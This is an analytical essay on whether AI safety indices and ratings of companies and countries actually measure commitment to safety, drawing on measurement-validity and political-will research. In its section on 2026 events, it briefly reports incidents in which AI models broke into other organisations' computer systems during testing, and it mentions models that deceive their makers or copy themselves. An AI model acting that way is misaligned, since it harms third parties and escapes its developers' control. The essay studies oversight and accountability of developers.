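If the model is right, the correlation between two subjects equals the product of their loadings. A correlation of 1 means two sets of marks rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship. For example, loadings of 0.9 for algebra and 0.8 for geometry imply a correlation of 0.72. The researcher looks for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations, and adds another factor if one isn't enough.

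Gore and colleagues (2014) applied factor analysis to the AIDS Program Effort Index to test whether its items group as its designers assumed. If the designers put the items in the right categories, ratings on two human rights items should correlate more strongly with each other across countries than with ratings on resources. If all the ratings rise and fall together, the raters may have formed one general impression of each programme and used it to rate every category.

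The AI Safety Index allows a rough check of this kind. Across the nine companies, the letter grades for five of the six domains correlate with one another at 0.85 to 0.97. Current harms, the domain that covers results more than practices, correlates with the others at only 0.60 to 0.79. In a principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis, a single dimension accounts for about 88% of the variation in the six domains.

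So five of the domains may largely measure the same thing, which would get five-sixths of the weight. These figures don't show whether that thing is commitment, staff, openness or reputation. Nine companies are also too few for firm estimates, and much of the pattern comes from the gap between the top three and the rest. Among the other six, the correlation between risk assessment and current harms is about −0.3.

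### Indices of countries

Indices of countries mix even more kinds of evidence, and few are mainly about safety. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) covers nine of them, and others have appeared since, such as the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) notes that some indices emphasise innovation and investment while others cover ethics, governance or skills.

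The *Global Index for AI Safety* combines six pillars, which measure very different things, into a score out of 100. The United States scores 76.0, Britain 74.6, China 72.7 and South Korea 70.3, while Peru comes last with 15.8.

| Pillar | What goes into it | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | A cybersecurity index and a count of AI incidents | Security and exposure to harm |
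| National institutions | AI safety institutes and similar bodies | Institutional commitment, on paper |
| Governance instruments | Laws and frameworks related to AI safety | Institutional commitment, on paper |
| Research | Papers and patents on AI safety | Research output, and so partly size and wealth |
| International participation | Ten declarations, meetings and other initiatives | Stated commitment, partly by companies and academics |
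| Existential safety | Government planning and the grades of AI companies | Mostly which companies a country hosts |

None of the pillars covers spending. The incident count penalizes countries that use AI heavily, since more use creates more opportunities for incidents. Worldwide, the number of incidents in the index's data rose from 366 in 2022 to 7,979 in 2024, which reflects the spread of AI more than any government's attitude. The pillar for international participation gives countries credit for what their citizens do. For ten countries, including Russia and Sweden, the only entry is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 2023 open letter that individuals signed.

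Even the two pillars closest to commitment are unreliable. Argentina took part in none of the ten international initiatives, yet it ranks 13th, ahead of Italy and India. The index counts Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security as an AI safety institution, but the government announced it as a tool against cybercrime. Like much of Britain's AI security package, the unit uses AI for security rather than working to make AI safe.

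The index may also underrate members of the European Union. Its compilers found laws or frameworks related to AI safety in only 17 of the 40 countries. The sample includes 13 EU members, all subject to the EU's AI Act, and eight other countries that the compilers credit with both laws and frameworks. That makes 21, so the compilers can't have counted the Act for every member. They conclude that developed countries are generally better prepared, which fits the top of the table. But Denmark, with 19.1 points, and Belgium, with 17.1, score below India and Indonesia, perhaps because they left much of the work on such laws and frameworks to the EU.

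The oddest pillar is existential safety. Government planning is supposed to make up 60% of it, but the compilers found none in any country. The other 40% comes from the grades that the Future of Life Institute gave six companies in 2024, all based in the United States, Britain or China. Canada could get nothing for this part because it had no company in the index, while Britain got credit for Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company. The two indices are also less independent than they look, because Yi Zeng, who heads the institutes behind the country index, was one of the seven reviewers for the 2026 company index.

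The *Global Index for AI Safety* is based on the framework of the AGILE Index, a broader measure of AI governance by the same group. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* that the AGILE Index's first edition, in February 2024, covered 14 countries. They published the second in July 2025. Because the AGILE Index covers AI governance as a whole, a country can do well on it for reasons that have little to do with safety.

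Trust and safety accounts for one fifth of the available points in the second *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). Its methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), gives equal weight to five dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. A country that scored zero on trust and safety could still get 80% of the points, before any penalty.

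The index has 38 indicators. Seventeen cover government policy frameworks and initiatives, and these come closest to measuring commitment. Five cover the work of civil society groups, and fifteen cover enabling conditions, which are closer to a measure of capacity. A government could score well on the last two sets of indicators because its country has active campaigners and good universities.

The last indicator, which covers AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, is applied as a penalty to the country's final score. A penalty is a compromise between an average and a cap. Good results on other indicators do not reduce it, but a country with a high enough score can still rank well despite it. If the penalty were 10 points, a country that fell from 80 to 70 would rank above a country with 65 points and no penalty.

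Levy Yeyati (2025) finds that the leading indices of AI readiness, which measure how well prepared countries are to use AI, diverge from one another and are conceptually inconsistent. He argues that they reward formal strategies and patents and overlook countries that adapt informally or put AI to use first, which particularly disadvantages Latin America and the Caribbean. He proposes replacing the single score with a transparent baseline and a separate measure of capacities that depend on local context. An index of commitment could be split similarly, with laws and institutions in one score and papers, patents and incidents in another. This would keep a small country with a strict law and few researchers from looking less committed than a large one with many researchers and no law.

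## Whether the scores measure commitment

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute concluded from its index that companies' "safety commitment" was lagging far behind their ambition to build more capable systems. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* presents ratings by the nonprofit SaferAI, whose stated aims are better risk management and more accountability. Both encourage readers to treat a score for what companies do or publish as a sign of what they intend.

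The objection to this has four steps:

1. Commitment is an intention, and it includes a willingness to go on bearing costs.
2. The indicators mostly record what a company discloses, what it has the capacity to do and which rules it obeys.
3. Disclosure, capacity and compliance can all change while the intention stays the same.
4. So a score may rise or fall for reasons that have nothing to do with commitment.

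Someone could reject the first step by defining commitment as a set of good practices. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, urge researchers to keep disputes about concepts apart from questions about measurement, by first settling what they mean by a word and then asking whether their scores "meaningfully capture the ideas contained in the corresponding concept". An index could be a valid measure of good practices, but it would not show whether a company will keep them up once they become expensive, which is what most people want to know when they ask about commitment.

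The claim about the indicators is mostly right. The Future of Life Institute itself writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. Reviewers also had trouble interpreting a lack of information. Some found little to evaluate in how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation at those companies. A few indicators come closer to measuring intention, such as the one on military work, where a company may have to turn down a contract.

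The third step is hard to deny. If xAI's staff had returned the questionnaire this year, its score would probably have gone up without anyone there caring more about safety. But the conclusion is only that the score *may* track something else. Doctors can infer infection from fever, even though heatstroke also causes fever, because fever and infection occur together often enough. Adcock and Collier's tests can help show how closely scores and commitment go together. They check whether the indicators cover the concept, and whether the score agrees with other measures of it, differs from measures of other things, and predicts what it should.

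### What the indicators leave out

A measure has valid content if it covers the whole concept and nothing else. The July 2026 index leaves out the part of commitment that is hardest to fake. None of its 37 indicators measures a company's total spending on safety or the releases it has delayed, although funding for outside researchers counts towards one. The index also includes four sets of benchmark results, which depend on engineering skill as well as effort.

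SaferAI's ratings are narrower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, from how they identify risks to who makes the decisions. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the matter and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

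These scores cover only what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may underrate a company that takes great care but publishes little, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its tests, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The scores also reflect whether a process exists rather than how good it is, so a company can earn marks for setting a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

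The scores also depend on the raters' own views of risk. Cohere's framework leaves out the danger of AI systems that copy themselves, on the grounds that the research on it is immature and lacks clear theories of how the harm would happen. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere no more than 10% for justifying what it left out. But Cohere could be wrong about the research and still care about the risk.

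For these reasons, the SaferAI score is a poor measure of commitment. It is a good measure of what companies have promised in writing, which is all the paper's title claims. A regulator can't enforce a promise that is too vague to break, so the score is useful, for example, under California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework.

### Whether separate ratings agree

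Different measures of the same thing should agree. Adcock and Collier call checking for this convergent validation. A third set of ratings comes from AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that scores companies on matters such as testing, safety research and preparation for models that deceive their makers. The table shows each source's ranking of the five developers that all three cover.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
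|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (2.66) | 1st (34%) | 1st (27%) |
| OpenAI | 2nd (2.28) | 2nd (33%) | 3rd (17%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd (2.01) | 4th (20%) | 2nd (21%) |
| Meta | 4th (1.32) | 3rd (21%) | 4th (5%) |
| xAI | 5th (0.65) | 5th (16%) | 5th (3%) |

The three rankings are very similar. The institute's ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the others. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders of five companies would match the institute's at least that well, so the similarity is unlikely to be luck. The other two rankings have a correlation of 0.7 with each other.

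The ratings by the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch are not independent. To assess safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and consulted the evidence SaferAI had collected, though its own reviewers did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's record of which companies had published safety research. All three rely heavily on the same public documents, so they all have more to give a company credit for if it publishes a lot.

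A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a company's commitment, its openness and an error, that the three are unrelated, and that two raters see the same commitment and the same openness but make separate errors of similar size. The correlation between their ratings is then

*r* = (*V*c + *V*o) / (*V*c + *V*o + *V*e)

where *V*c, *V*o and *V*e are the amounts of variation that come from commitment, openness and error. If these are 8, 1 and 1, the correlation is 0.9. If they are 1, 8 and 1, it is still 0.9, although commitment now accounts for only a tenth of the variation in each rating. Agreement shows that the raters are picking up something real about the companies. It can't show what that is.

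The disagreements are more informative. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters give credit for research and published tests, where Google DeepMind does better. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings complement each other because they measure different dimensions of safety practice. That's a sensible explanation, but it weakens the case for convergence, because the ratings would then be measuring different things even when they agree.

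Stein-Perlman (2025), who created AI Lab Watch, writes in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he doesn't "feel great about the numbers" and sees the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then displays so many numbers, he answered that they convey a lot of real information and are much better than any existing substitute. This is a fair defence of the scorecard as a guide to the evidence, because a reader who wants to know why Meta scored 5% can click through to the reasons and disagree with them.

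A stronger test of convergence would use evidence that the public documents don't contain. Researchers could interview staff at each company in confidence, or ask auditors to compare safety budgets, without looking at the published grades. If the resulting ranking matched the published one, openness would be a much less likely explanation for the agreement.

### Size, wealth and openness

A measure of commitment should also differ from measures of other things. A bathroom scale that gave taller people higher readings regardless of their weight would be a poor scale, even if its readings were consistent. Adcock and Collier call this test discriminant validation. For AI, the most obvious things a commitment score might measure instead are size, wealth and openness.

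A company's size explains little about its score. Google, Meta and Alibaba were already very large before Anthropic was founded, yet Anthropic scores higher than any of them. In SaferAI's ratings, G42, a much smaller company from Abu Dhabi, got 24%, ahead of Microsoft and Amazon at 18% and Nvidia at 16%. When Wang and colleagues checked 16 companies' promises to the White House, Apple came last.

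The companies at the top all train the most advanced models, as do most of the Frontier Model Forum members that led on the White House promises. Developers of advanced models have more dangerous capabilities to test for, more safety researchers to run the tests, and more legal duties to document the results. They may also be more committed, since people who worry about powerful AI founded some of them. To separate commitment from capability, a researcher would have to compare companies whose models are about equally capable, and there are too few such companies for a firm answer.

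The *Global Index for AI Safety* favours countries with many scientists because it counts papers and patents. It doesn't simply reward rich countries, since Denmark and Belgium score below India and Indonesia, which have far lower incomes per person.

Openness is harder to separate from the company scores. The five companies that completed the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire are also the top five in its ranking. If the two were unrelated, this would happen only once in 126 times. Returning the questionnaire earns some credit directly, but if a reviewer weighted the indicators equally, it would add at most about 0.07 points to the overall score. That is enough to explain Z.ai's 0.01-point lead over Alibaba Cloud, but not Meta's much larger lead over both. The answers also gave reviewers evidence about practices that the other four companies did not disclose. Alternatively, companies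 that care about safety may be more willing to answer questions about it.

The AI Safety Index measures more than general openness. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are all in the middle group for transparency, but their safety grades range from C+ to F. The two rankings do partly agree, since xAI and Mistral are in the bottom group for transparency and both failed the safety index. The safety index may also still reward openness about safety in particular.

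Transparency scores may partly reflect who a company's customers are, not only how committed it is. The top three companies, IBM (95 points), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may insist on documents that ordinary users never ask for. Wan and colleagues, however, think the large differences between companies mostly reflect how much priority each gives to transparency.

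Motives and resources matter less for accountability. People who live next to a chemical plant want it to have a working alarm, whether the owner installed it out of kindness, out of fear of a fine or because he could easily afford it. Similarly, a grade showing that a developer barely tests its models is useful to people its models could harm, even if the developer has good intentions and too few staff. The grade is misleading only if someone reads it as a judgement of the developer's character.

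### What 2026 showed about prediction

Adcock and Collier's remaining test is whether a measure relates to other things as a well-supported theory predicts. If the index measures commitment to safety, companies with higher scores should hold back more often when they have something to lose by it, and perhaps have fewer accidents.

Events since July 2026, when the index ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, offer a check on its scores. Both companies have disclosed serious incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' computer systems, and both have paused some training. OpenAI also shelved a planned release after internal safety tests, as Reuters reported in September, and Anthropic put off new releases in November. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the reviewers could not have adjusted their grades to fit these events.

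The index's two best companies had accidents that a careful developer is supposed to prevent, so its grades look bad as a ranking of who would have accidents. But they look fairly good as a warning. The reviewers had never called either company safe, and they gave both a D+ for existential safety, which includes how well a company monitors and controls the models it uses internally. They also noticed that companies had barely examined the risks of using a model internally before its release. OpenAI had told the institute that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess those risks first. This was roughly the right thing to worry about, because the incidents happened in the companies' own tests rather than in customers' hands.

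A defender of the index could go further and say that it correctly predicted disclosure and restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI had some of the best grades for information sharing, and both told the public what had happened. However, the victims were other organisations that could have found out and gone public themselves, so keeping quiet would have been risky. Withholding a release is better evidence of commitment because it costs money. But a company that holds back after a public scandal, with customers and regulators watching, may be protecting its reputation.

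The reviewers also didn't expect this much restraint. They had criticised both companies for weakening their pledges to pause. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said when the index came out that companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Within three months OpenAI had withheld a model because of its own tests. A single case doesn't refute Russell, but it suggests that a weaker written pledge isn't a reliable sign that a company will never hold back a model.

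It is also possible that the events say nothing about commitment, because Anthropic and OpenAI run some of the most capable systems and so have more to report. The number of incidents that a company reports depends on four things:

reported incidents = risky tests × incidents per test × share detected × share disclosed

Counting reported incidents can make a careless developer look safer than a careful one. Suppose one developer runs 1,000 risky tests, has an incident in 1% of them, detects 80% of the incidents and discloses 90% of those it detects. It will report about seven. Another runs 100 tests, has an incident in 5% of them, detects 20% of the incidents and discloses 10% of those it detects. It will most likely report none, although each of its tests is five times as likely to have an incident.

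This last explanation is the hardest to rule out, because the companies with the highest scores are also among those with the most capable models. The incidents are therefore only weak evidence against the index, and the disclosures are only weak evidence for it. The withheld release is slightly stronger evidence. A proper test would need the number of incidents per thousand tests at all nine companies, how long each company took to disclose them, and how many incidents the company missed but an outside auditor found. It would also help to see what a low-ranked developer does once it has a model as capable as the leaders' models.

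In SaferAI's ratings, Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy and ranked it first of the 12. Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped the unconditional pledge to pause, which suggests that the score did not measure a settled intention. Stelling and colleagues never claimed that it did, and they had already found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

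A score can help with accountability even if it doesn't predict anything. In July 2026 the institute recorded that OpenAI tested late, so anyone can check in a later edition whether the company now tests earlier. Without that record, the company could more easily claim that it had always done so.

### How companies can raise their scores

Once a score matters, the governments and developers it covers have a reason to improve the indicator instead of what it is supposed to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. It can ruin an indicator that worked well when nobody paid attention to it.

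Suppose that half of all developers are committed to safety, and that 80% of the committed ones and 20% of the others publish a policy to protect whistleblowers. A developer with a published policy then has an 80% chance of being committed. Suppose an index then starts to give marks for such policies, and the shares rise to 95% and 85%. The proportion of developers with a policy rises from 50% to 90% even though no more of them are committed, and the chance that a developer with a policy is committed falls to 53%.

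Something like this may have happened with a real indicator. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised companies on how to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort", and suggested that Anthropic publish its full whistleblowing policy to match OpenAI. A year later Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the nine companies in the institute's index that had published one. The index may have prompted Anthropic to publish, or the company may have planned to anyway. Either way, the result is more than a better grade, because employees can now hold the company to what it wrote.

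But a policy can earn marks before anyone knows whether it protects people. The institute's reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well for quality while the company was enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. Other advice from the institute is much harder to follow just for appearances. In 2026 it told OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the company's Safety Advisory Group, which would require those leaders to give up some power.

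The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows that a score can depend heavily on how the data are collected. In 2023 researchers gathered public information themselves, and the average company scored 37 out of 100. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Much of the rise came from new disclosures, which the average company made on 16.6 indicators. The companies did become more open, which was the purpose of the index, but they may have done so mainly because the researchers asked them for the information.

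By 2025 the average had fallen back to about 41. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean that every company became more secretive, although some did. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, when it was still in the top three. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and discussed their scores with the researchers did considerably better, and they conclude that the scores depend a good deal on how much effort companies put in. All five Frontier Model Forum members they scored ended up in the middle, so they also suspect that large developers try to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a high one.

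Ratings of written frameworks may be the easiest to game. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best practice from any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They fairly present this as proof that higher standards are feasible, but it also means that a company with a typical score could triple it by copying its rivals' best paragraphs. G42 came third with a framework that SaferAI, which Stelling and colleagues worked for, had helped to write. They disclose this, and it is fine to ask experts for help. But the help improved the document, and a reader can't tell whether it changed anything else at G42.

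Companies could game even the tests of how models behave. If the questions in a safety benchmark end up in a model's training data, the model can score well because it has seen the answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports.

Naming a score accurately removes part of the problem. If a company discloses more just to improve its rank on a transparency index, the index has worked, whatever the company's motive. But motive matters for an index meant to help people "discern genuine safety measures from empty commitments", as the Future of Life Institute puts it, because a policy that a company publishes only to raise its score could be the kind of empty commitment that readers want to detect.

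Changing the indicators regularly would make them harder to game but would also make the scores harder to compare over time. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators mostly the same so that readers can follow each company's progress, but this also gives companies time to learn what earns marks. Wan and colleagues changed theirs, so nobody can say exactly how much of the fall from 58 to 41 was real. An index could keep a fixed core of indicators for comparison and add a few checks that companies can't prepare for, such as asking an auditor to pick one promise at random from each framework and find out whether the company kept it.

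## Whether commitment explains what governments and companies do

An auditor who checked randomly chosen promises could find out whether a company had kept them, but not why. People usually explain the result by saying that the company was or wasn't committed. Many political scientists think such explanations are worth little. According to Fox and colleagues, they consider leaders' personal qualities idiosyncratic and poor predictors of policy, so they look at institutions, political culture and party competition instead. On one such account, a policy reaches the agenda when a persistent problem, a ready-made solution and an opening such as an election or a crisis come together, and a committed leader is not enough without them.

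If the sceptics are right, even a perfect measure of commitment would be little help in predicting what an AI developer or government will do next.

### An explanation that fits every failure

In *Political Will, Constituency Building, and Public Support in Rule of Law Programs*, Hammergren (1998) complains that political will is "never defined except by its absence" and so becomes the explanation for every policy that fails. *Understanding 'Political Will'* (2004), a research paper for Britain's Department for International Development, calls the term a catch-all so vague that it "does little to enrich our understanding" of politics. The paper is an unsigned appendix to James Manor's *Politicking for the Poor*, a report on research he did with Marcus Melo and Njuguna Ng'ethe.

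The reasoning they object to goes in a circle:

1. A government's reform fails.
2. An observer concludes that the government lacked political will.
3. When someone asks how she knows, she points out that the reform failed.
4. When someone asks why it failed, she answers that the government lacked political will.

No failure could count against this explanation, because each failure is taken as evidence for it. Fox and colleagues credit Jeremy Youde with the point that HIV researchers reasoned the same way about success when they praised governments for low infection rates. Anyone who then credited the low rates to commitment would find a perfect correlation, but would learn nothing about whether commitment lowered the rates, because the commitment had been inferred from them.

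It is easy to attribute an AI developer's decision to its level of commitment after the fact. Critics say a company lacks commitment to safety if it releases a risky model, while admirers say it has plenty if it holds the model back. Neither group has explained the decision unless they could have predicted it beforehand.

The vagueness also makes it hard to settle whether reform needs political will at all. In *Political Will*, Heather Marquette of the University of Birmingham criticises the term but still writes that reforms "simply don't happen" without it. Hammergren studied American-funded projects to reform the courts in Latin America and found almost no government that had shown a major interest in reform before a donor offered to pay for it. In El Salvador and Panama, foreign money and attention took the place of local will and produced considerable change, though she doubted the change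 would last. In Costa Rica, judges began a reform while the political elite was busy with other things.

Marquette could reply that the will developed during the projects, and Hammergren did find that interest in reform grew as they went on. But if so, commitment is partly a result of reform, and someone who measures it afterwards will mistake an effect for a cause.

### What critics would use instead

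*Understanding change as politics not political will* (Pedley 2024), a note for the British government, advises officials to ask who could bring about a change, what would motivate them, and what stands in their way. The answers usually involve incentives, veto players, collective action problems or coalitions.

Incentives are what people stand to gain or lose. Pedley describes two districts in central Ghana, identified only as AK and TM. In AK, where many teachers were absent, the district chief executive was competing with the sitting MP to be their party's next candidate. He preferred building classrooms, which voters could see, to making teachers more accountable, which they couldn't. TM had little such rivalry, so its politicians and education officials worked together, and far fewer teachers were absent. The districts may have differed in other ways, but the rivalry is a more useful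 explanation than a lack of will because it suggests what would have to change. ESID's *Researching the politics of development*, which draws on nearly a decade of work across 26 countries, traces many of a leader's incentives to how concentrated or dispersed power is.

A veto player is someone who must agree before a change can happen. Suppose that each veto player has an 80% chance of agreeing to a reform, independently of the others. The reform then has a 41% chance of passing with four veto players (0.8⁴) and only a 17% chance with eight. With eight, it would probably fail even though each of them was probably willing to agree.

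*How Reform Happens* (Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer, 2026) covers 3,590 successful and failed regulatory reforms in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. Within countries, attempts at technological reform succeeded more often than administrative or legal ones. Djankov and colleagues consider this consistent with the importance of veto points, the stages at which someone can block a change. A country's general enthusiasm for reform can't explain the difference, because the comparison is within countries. But governments may care more about some kinds of reform than others, and new technology may be easier to introduce than a new law.

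In a collective action problem, people who would all benefit from acting together fail to do so. The ICLD brief on corruption argues that a politician does best in the short term by professing to fight corruption while doing little. Even a sincere politician may hold back if she expects no support, because she would risk her position for nothing. Pedley quotes the World Bank's distinction between coordination problems, where people need to know what others will do, and cooperation problems, where each person gains by leaving the work to others.

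Commitment still matters when AI developers face a collective action problem, because it helps determine which kind they face. If every developer would rather pause than race, as long as the others pause too, good evidence of each other's intentions may be enough. If each would rather keep going while the others pause, they also need someone to enforce the agreement.

Hudson, Mcloughlin and colleagues (2018) focus mainly on coalitions in *Inside the black box of political will*, a review of ten years of research by the Developmental Leadership Program, which the Australian government funded. They call political will a black box because people see reforms succeed or fail without seeing what happens inside. In Tonga, opponents marched against a UN convention on discrimination against women in 2015, and its ratification was blocked. An Egyptian coalition that supported the same convention worked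 quietly, away from the media, and had more success. They argue that change needs motivated individuals who form a coalition and win an argument about which rules are legitimate.

The first ingredient on that list is motivation, so Hudson and colleagues still include will in their explanation. They also define developmental leadership as the process of "making good change happen", which comes close to making the explanation circular again, although they accept that such leadership sometimes fails.

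The critics who cite veto players or incentives instead can make the same mistake as people who blame a lack of will, if they identify a veto player only after a reform has failed or infer a politician's incentives from what he did. But observers can often identify veto players in advance, because a constitution or a company's rules specify whose consent a change needs.

A lack of will and an obstacle can also both explain the same failure. *Understanding 'Political Will'* lists reasons a leader might lose the will to act, including organised opposition, incapable administrators, a shortage of money and the risk to the leader's reputation. If a minister drops a bill because she knows the upper house will reject it, she has lost the will to pass it, but the upper house has also stopped it. The upper house's opposition is the better explanation because it also accounts for her loss of will.

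### Why developers weakened their pledges to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all diluted or abandoned pledges to pause between February 2025 and the middle of 2026. Their commitment to safety may have fallen, or competition may have made pausing costlier. A simple rule helps to separate the two. A developer will pause if

*v* × *s* > *c*

- *v* is how much it values preventing the harm, in dollars. This is roughly its commitment.
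- *s* is the share of the harm that its own pause would prevent, which is small if rivals would soon release something just as dangerous.
- *c* is what the pause would cost it.

With invented figures in millions of dollars, either change leads to the same decision.

| Situation | *v* | *s* | *c* | *v* × *s* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 0.3 | 200 | 300 | Pauses |
| Commitment falls | 500 | 0.3 | 200 | 150 | Carries on |
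| Rivals catch up | 1,000 | 0.1 | 300 | 100 | Carries on |

Someone who sees only that the developer is no longer willing to pause can't tell the second row from the third, but the two explanations lead to different expectations about other things.

| What to look at | If commitment fell | If competition made pausing costlier |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures that give rivals no advantage | They weaken too | They stay or grow |
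| A good law that would bind every developer | The developer has little interest in it | The developer supports it |
| What happens if rivals stop or fall behind | The pledge stays weak | The developer restores it |
| Developers under the same pressure | They act differently if only some lost their commitment | They all weaken their pledges |

On the first test, Anthropic's conduct fits the competition explanation better, because when it dropped its pledge it kept its existing safeguards and added new reports on risk. Its later decision to guarantee access to the full reports to fewer staff fits less well, but that was a small change.

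The companies differ on the second test. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill requiring independent audits, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it. A company that fears its caution will put it behind competitors should welcome a rule that requires them to be careful too. Support for the bill is only moderate evidence of commitment, since large developers may also like rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow, and an audit costs much less than a pause.

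Nobody has been able to run the third test properly, because the leading developers have not all stopped. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 came without an agreement among them, so competition doesn't make every pause impossible. But the company's models had broken into other organisations' systems earlier that year, which probably made carrying on as before less attractive.

As for the fourth, it is more likely that the four companies were under a common pressure than that they independently stopped caring about safety within about eighteen months. That pressure could have been political as well as commercial, since the US government had turned against regulation in the same period. It was not equally strong for all of them. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it could survive a long pause more easily than Anthropic could. Yet Google DeepMind's pledge was among the weakest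 to begin with. This may reflect weaker commitment, although chatbots also threaten Google's search business.

A closer comparison would be between two developers offered the same terms. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. If a rival of similar size accepted the terms Anthropic refused, competition alone could not explain why they chose differently, because both companies faced it.

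It is also possible that neither commitment nor competition changed much. Suppose that pausing would always have cost a developer $100 million more than it thought the pause was worth, and that promising to pause brings it $20 million in goodwill. If there is a 5% chance that it will have to pause, the promise costs $5 million on average and is worth making. Once the chance reaches 60%, the promise costs $60 million on average and is worth withdrawing. Anthropic changed its policy as its models approached the more demanding thresholds, which fits this explanation too. In that case, its commitment did not fall but was always weaker than the pledge implied.

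The evidence favours competition and the approaching thresholds over a collapse of commitment as an explanation for what Anthropic did. The evidence is weaker for the other three developers, whose reasons are less well documented. But commitment still matters, because a developer's decision to pause depends on both what it would lose by pausing and how committed it is. The amount of pressure needed to make a company give up a pledge is perhaps the best available measure of how committed it was.

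### Three replies to the critics

*Understanding 'Political Will'* keeps the term but defines it narrowly, as one politician's determination to do and say what will bring about a desired result. The definition leaves out money, administrative capacity and opposition. An observer can recognise this determination by what the politician is prepared to risk, such as time, funds and political capital. For example, Digvijay Singh, who ran the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, accepted every recommendation of a conference of Dalits (people formerly called untouchables), although he expected many other voters to object. The researchers interviewed Singh and an aide about the decision, and could judge his determination from the risk he took, whether or not the policies then worked.

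A narrow definition of will avoids circular reasoning if researchers fix it, and preferably score people on it, before they know the outcome. Will defined this narrowly explains less. Manor concludes that a leader's will is never sufficient and explains only a small part of any success in helping the poor. However, the project's researchers chose three leaders who appeared to have succeeded. Their cases can show that they needed skill and favourable conditions as well as determination. Showing how much difference determination made would require comparing them with equally skilful leaders who lacked it, or with determined leaders who failed.

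María Victoria Murillo's work on Latin America provides better evidence that beliefs matter. Murillo (2011), in *Political Bias in Policy Convergence*, observes that right-wing rulers and populist presidents both privatised state companies from the 1980s on, but not in the same way. The right-wing reformers were true believers in free markets. The populists were converts who had come round to privatisation under economic pressure. Americas Quarterly's *Political Competition, Partisanship, and Policy Making in Latin America Public Utilities*, a review of her book on electricity and telecommunications, reports that converts were as likely as true believers to start reforms, but designed them differently:

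| | True believers | Converts |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the market | Fewer rules for businesses | Limits on foreign capital |
| Duties of companies | Few | Obligations for new investors |
| Regulator | Weak | Independent |

Whether a government reformed at all depended heavily on its opponents. *Political Competition and Policy Adoption* (2005), a study of 18 countries, finds that credible competition from left-wing parties cut the chance of privatisation by at least 75%. Political competition also affected the pace of reform, after accounting for financial pressure, technology and institutional constraints.

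So pressure strongly influenced whether and when governments acted, while their beliefs seem to have shaped the content of their reforms. This explanation is not circular as long as researchers classify a party by its record before the reform. It is less clear whether the politicians held these beliefs themselves. Populist presidents may have imposed duties on investors because their supporters demanded it, which would make the cause an incentive rather than a belief.

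For AI, the finding suggests looking at details that neither laws nor pressure from rivals dictate. Among developers that published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, a true believer and a convert might still differ in whether they set numerical thresholds or allowed an independent audit. But someone using a checklist could easily misinterpret the difference. In Latin America, the converts were the ones who set up independent regulators, so an index of commitment to market reform that gave credit for regulators would have ranked them above the true believers.

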